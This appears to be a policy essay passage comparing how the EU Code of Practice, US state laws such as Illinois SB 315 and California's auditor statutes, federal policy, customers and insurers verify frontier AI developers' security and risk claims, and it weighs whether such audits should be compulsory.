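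Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), each signatory names the attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and a group of about ten professional hackers with several months, up to €1 million and an existing set of cyberattack tools. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop similar attackers, but the Code does not set a numbered level. It cites RAND's report on model weights only as an example of guidance companies can compare themselves with. The drafters may have considered a firmer rule, since METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document apparently based on the third draft, called for at least SL3.

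The Code does not mention ISO 27001 or SOC 2 either. Signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same ground, so a certificate that included the training cluster could support part of a company's case. But many of the Code's measures are much more specific than Annex A. They come close to the evidence that the invented developer needed for its claim about the weights:

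| Part of the claim | Measures in the Code |
|---|---|
| Copies | a registry of every device and location that stores the weights |
| Accounts | approval of each person and program with access, checked at least every six months |
| Insiders | background checks, training, periodic integrity tests of staff |
| Break-ins | 256-bit encryption, frequent red teaming, rewards for finding flaws |
| Changes | alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |

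A signatory can replace most of these measures if it explains how the alternatives achieve the same objective. It can also skip the security commitment for a model less capable than one anybody can already download. The Code is weakest on outside checking, because it calls for independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company judges its own expertise.

The Code is stricter about testing the models. Companies must have qualified outside evaluators assess a model's systemic risks unless the model is similar to one already considered safe, or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. There are only a few hundred specialists worldwide, so companies might often use this second exception. A company that does must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether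 the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a report on each one by the time it goes on sale. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, so the Code does little to help a customer check the invented developer's claim, but it gives the AI Office, which has legal powers, the material to do so.

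### Published frameworks in California and New York

California passed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York passed the RAISE Act that December. Both apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. The laws share a template that places the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company with 600 staff could have revenue above or below that amount.

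A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, where it could mention an ISO certificate. But describing an approach is a modest requirement, and a developer that rarely hired outside assessors could probably comply by saying so.

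Even so, a published framework lets outsiders hold the company to its commitments. If the invented developer wrote in its framework that only 20 staff could copy its weights when 35 could, it would be breaking its own published rules and risking a penalty. The same statement in an advertisement would carry less legal risk.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows the same template but also requires a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

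The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit should work:

- The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents.
- The developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and restrict note-taking.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not an amount that depends on the result.
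- The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
- Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor mainly checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework. If the framework included the 20-person rule, the auditor could compare that rule with the company's access records. If the framework promised only to "limit access appropriately", 200 people might have access without the company clearly violating it. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, much as ISO 27001 gives them a reason to set a generous risk limit. The Illinois law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

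The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue and about what an AAL-2 audit would cost. A developer that cared only about money might skip its first audit. However, later violations can cost up to $3 million each, and the publicity would probably do more damage than the fines.

The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have shown that they are competent, but frontier AI still has no agreed audit standard or accreditation scheme, so it is unclear who is qualified.

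### California regulates the auditors

California has started to fill that gap. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit a company's compliance with California's AI laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

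SB 813 adds a voluntary category of auditor, the independent verification organisation, for those that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813*. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. This gives developers a reason to volunteer for one. The state must also try to avoid duplicate work, and Mondaq suggests that companies could reuse parts of an ISO 42001 or SOC 2 audit after checking what is missing.

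Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom ordered the state to bring much of the work forward to 2027. He also asked experts to advise by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers, as Anthropic has done with METR, and having them verify the developers' safety frameworks.

### The federal framework

The US federal government has taken a less public approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework on frontier models, and the National Security Agency's director decides which models it covers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported in October 2026 that the framework would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

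The order rules out any licensing requirement, but developers may not feel free to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Buyers don't know what the government tested or what counted as passing, so they cannot treat a model's release as evidence that it passed a particular test.

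Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (California Governor's Office, 2025) warned that a December 2025 federal order threatened to override them. California is an interested party, but a developer planning for an Illinois audit in 2028 has to consider that possibility.

### Customers and public buyers

Private customers can demand proof only from developers that want to sell to them. Before a large company buys access to a model, its security department usually sends the developer a questionnaire on topics such as encryption, staff screening and past breaches. The developer can often answer many of the questions by sending its ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report, so certificates count for more with customers than under any of these laws.

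Buyers' interests also help explain why developers certify the services they sell and leave out research. A bank that buys a support assistant wants to know whether its customers' conversations are safe. If somebody steals the model's weights, the bank may lose nothing, while the harm falls on whoever the thief attacks. Even a careful customer therefore has little reason to pay for an audit of the training cluster. The Illinois audits could change this a little, because their summaries will be public. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that they will affect vendor contracts and buyers' checks.

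Governments can ask for more because they buy on behalf of the public. In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose new certifications for companies selling AI to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest and explains that companies would have to attest to their own policies. This would be a first-party declaration, but it would be more credible than a statement on a company's website because a false declaration to a government customer can have serious consequences.

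Some critics think the order asks for too much. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill for applying strict standards regardless of how people used the systems. *California's AI Contradiction*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues that the order repeats that mistake.

### Insurers

An insurer has a direct financial interest in knowing how risky a developer is. Suppose one offers the invented developer up to $20 million of cover for leaks of customers' data. If it expects to pay the full amount once in 50 years, it needs to charge at least $400,000 a year. If an audit convinced it that such a leak would happen once in 100 years, it could charge $200,000. The developer would pay €20,000 for an ISO 27001 audit to save $200,000 a year, but that saving alone would not persuade it to pay $1 million for an AAL-2 audit.

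An insurer's financial interest in preventing damage also ends at the policy limit. If a thief used stolen model weights to cause $5 billion of damage, an insurer with a $20 million limit would pay no more than if the damage were $20 million. Insurance therefore encourages protection against ordinary losses more than against catastrophes.

Since January 2026, standard policy wording in the United States has allowed insurers to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A company that loses this cover has a reason to look for specialist AI insurance and to provide whatever evidence the new insurer requires.

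AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that the AI Underwriting Company published in 2025, is an attempt to supply that evidence. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification involves an outside audit and technical tests of the agent, with the tests repeated at least every three months, so it is closer to a product certificate than ISO 42001 is. The invented developer could use it to show how its support assistant responds to prompt injection, but not who can copy the weights of the underlying model. AIUC-1 has no special status under the EU or state laws described here.

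### Regulatory markets

In the "regulatory market" that Brundage and colleagues described in 2020, the government would license private firms to check whether developers achieve the results the government requires. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete on price and the quality of their methods, and the government would take away the licence of any firm that let bad products through. Supporters hope private firms will keep up with the technology better than a government agency could.

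The government has to be able to tell good checkers from bad ones. Suppose it decides that a model may give useful answers to at most 1 in 1,000 requests for help with building a weapon. A checker who sends 3,000 test requests and gets no useful answer can be about 95% confident that the model is within the limit. A cheaper competitor might send only 300. If the model gives useful answers to 5 in 1,000 requests, the competitor would get none about 22% of the time. Developers would prefer the cheaper checker, so the government would have to set a minimum number of tests or repeat some of them itself.

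SB 813 was originally closer to this idea. Its January 2026 version, sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*. A later analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, shows that audits could also have measured AI systems against an "advanced safety standard" that went beyond the law. The final version includes neither the commission nor the standard. California will decide which auditors are competent, but the auditors propose their own measures, and the state sets no result that a model must achieve.

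Unlike California, Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but does not license auditors. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, but neither state requires this.

### Should audits be compulsory?

Opponents of compulsory audits worry about cost, speed and conflicting rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). This objection has some force, since a developer with customers in California, Illinois and the EU may have to explain the same security measures in three formats. Reusing audits would help, and Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law if one is passed.

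The cost objection is weaker for the companies now covered, since even a $1 million audit is only 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year. Cost would matter more if the rules reached smaller companies. Mondaq cites projections that the number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue limit protects small developers in Illinois, but 200 models would be a lot of work for the few people able to audit them.

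How much an audit slows a developer depends on when it takes place. Illinois requires one a year and lets developers release models without waiting for the result, so the delay should be small. But this means a dangerous model could be in public use for months before an auditor examines it. An audit before each release would catch more problems, but it would also delay releases in a market where a few weeks make a difference.

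The risk of capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check, is harder to dismiss. Gujarat required pollution audits, but most of the results were worthless while plants chose and paid their own auditors. In Illinois, developers will also choose and pay their auditors. The ban on payments that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

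Supporters reply that voluntary checks have an even bigger flaw, because a company that expects a bad result can decline. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, as saying "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Even the developers most open to METR can choose what it reviews and when.

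Some developers also want legal requirements. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and supported both California laws, while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. It may expect binding rules to stop competitors from gaining by cutting corners, a hope expressed in the 2020 report. It would also benefit from a single national rule instead of several state ones, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than new competitors. These motives don't make the policy wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at the rules developers endorse.

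The Gujarat experiment suggests that legislators should care as much about who picks the auditor as about whether an audit is compulsory. Illinois could adopt Gujarat's reforms and have a state agency assign and pay the auditors, so that a developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.
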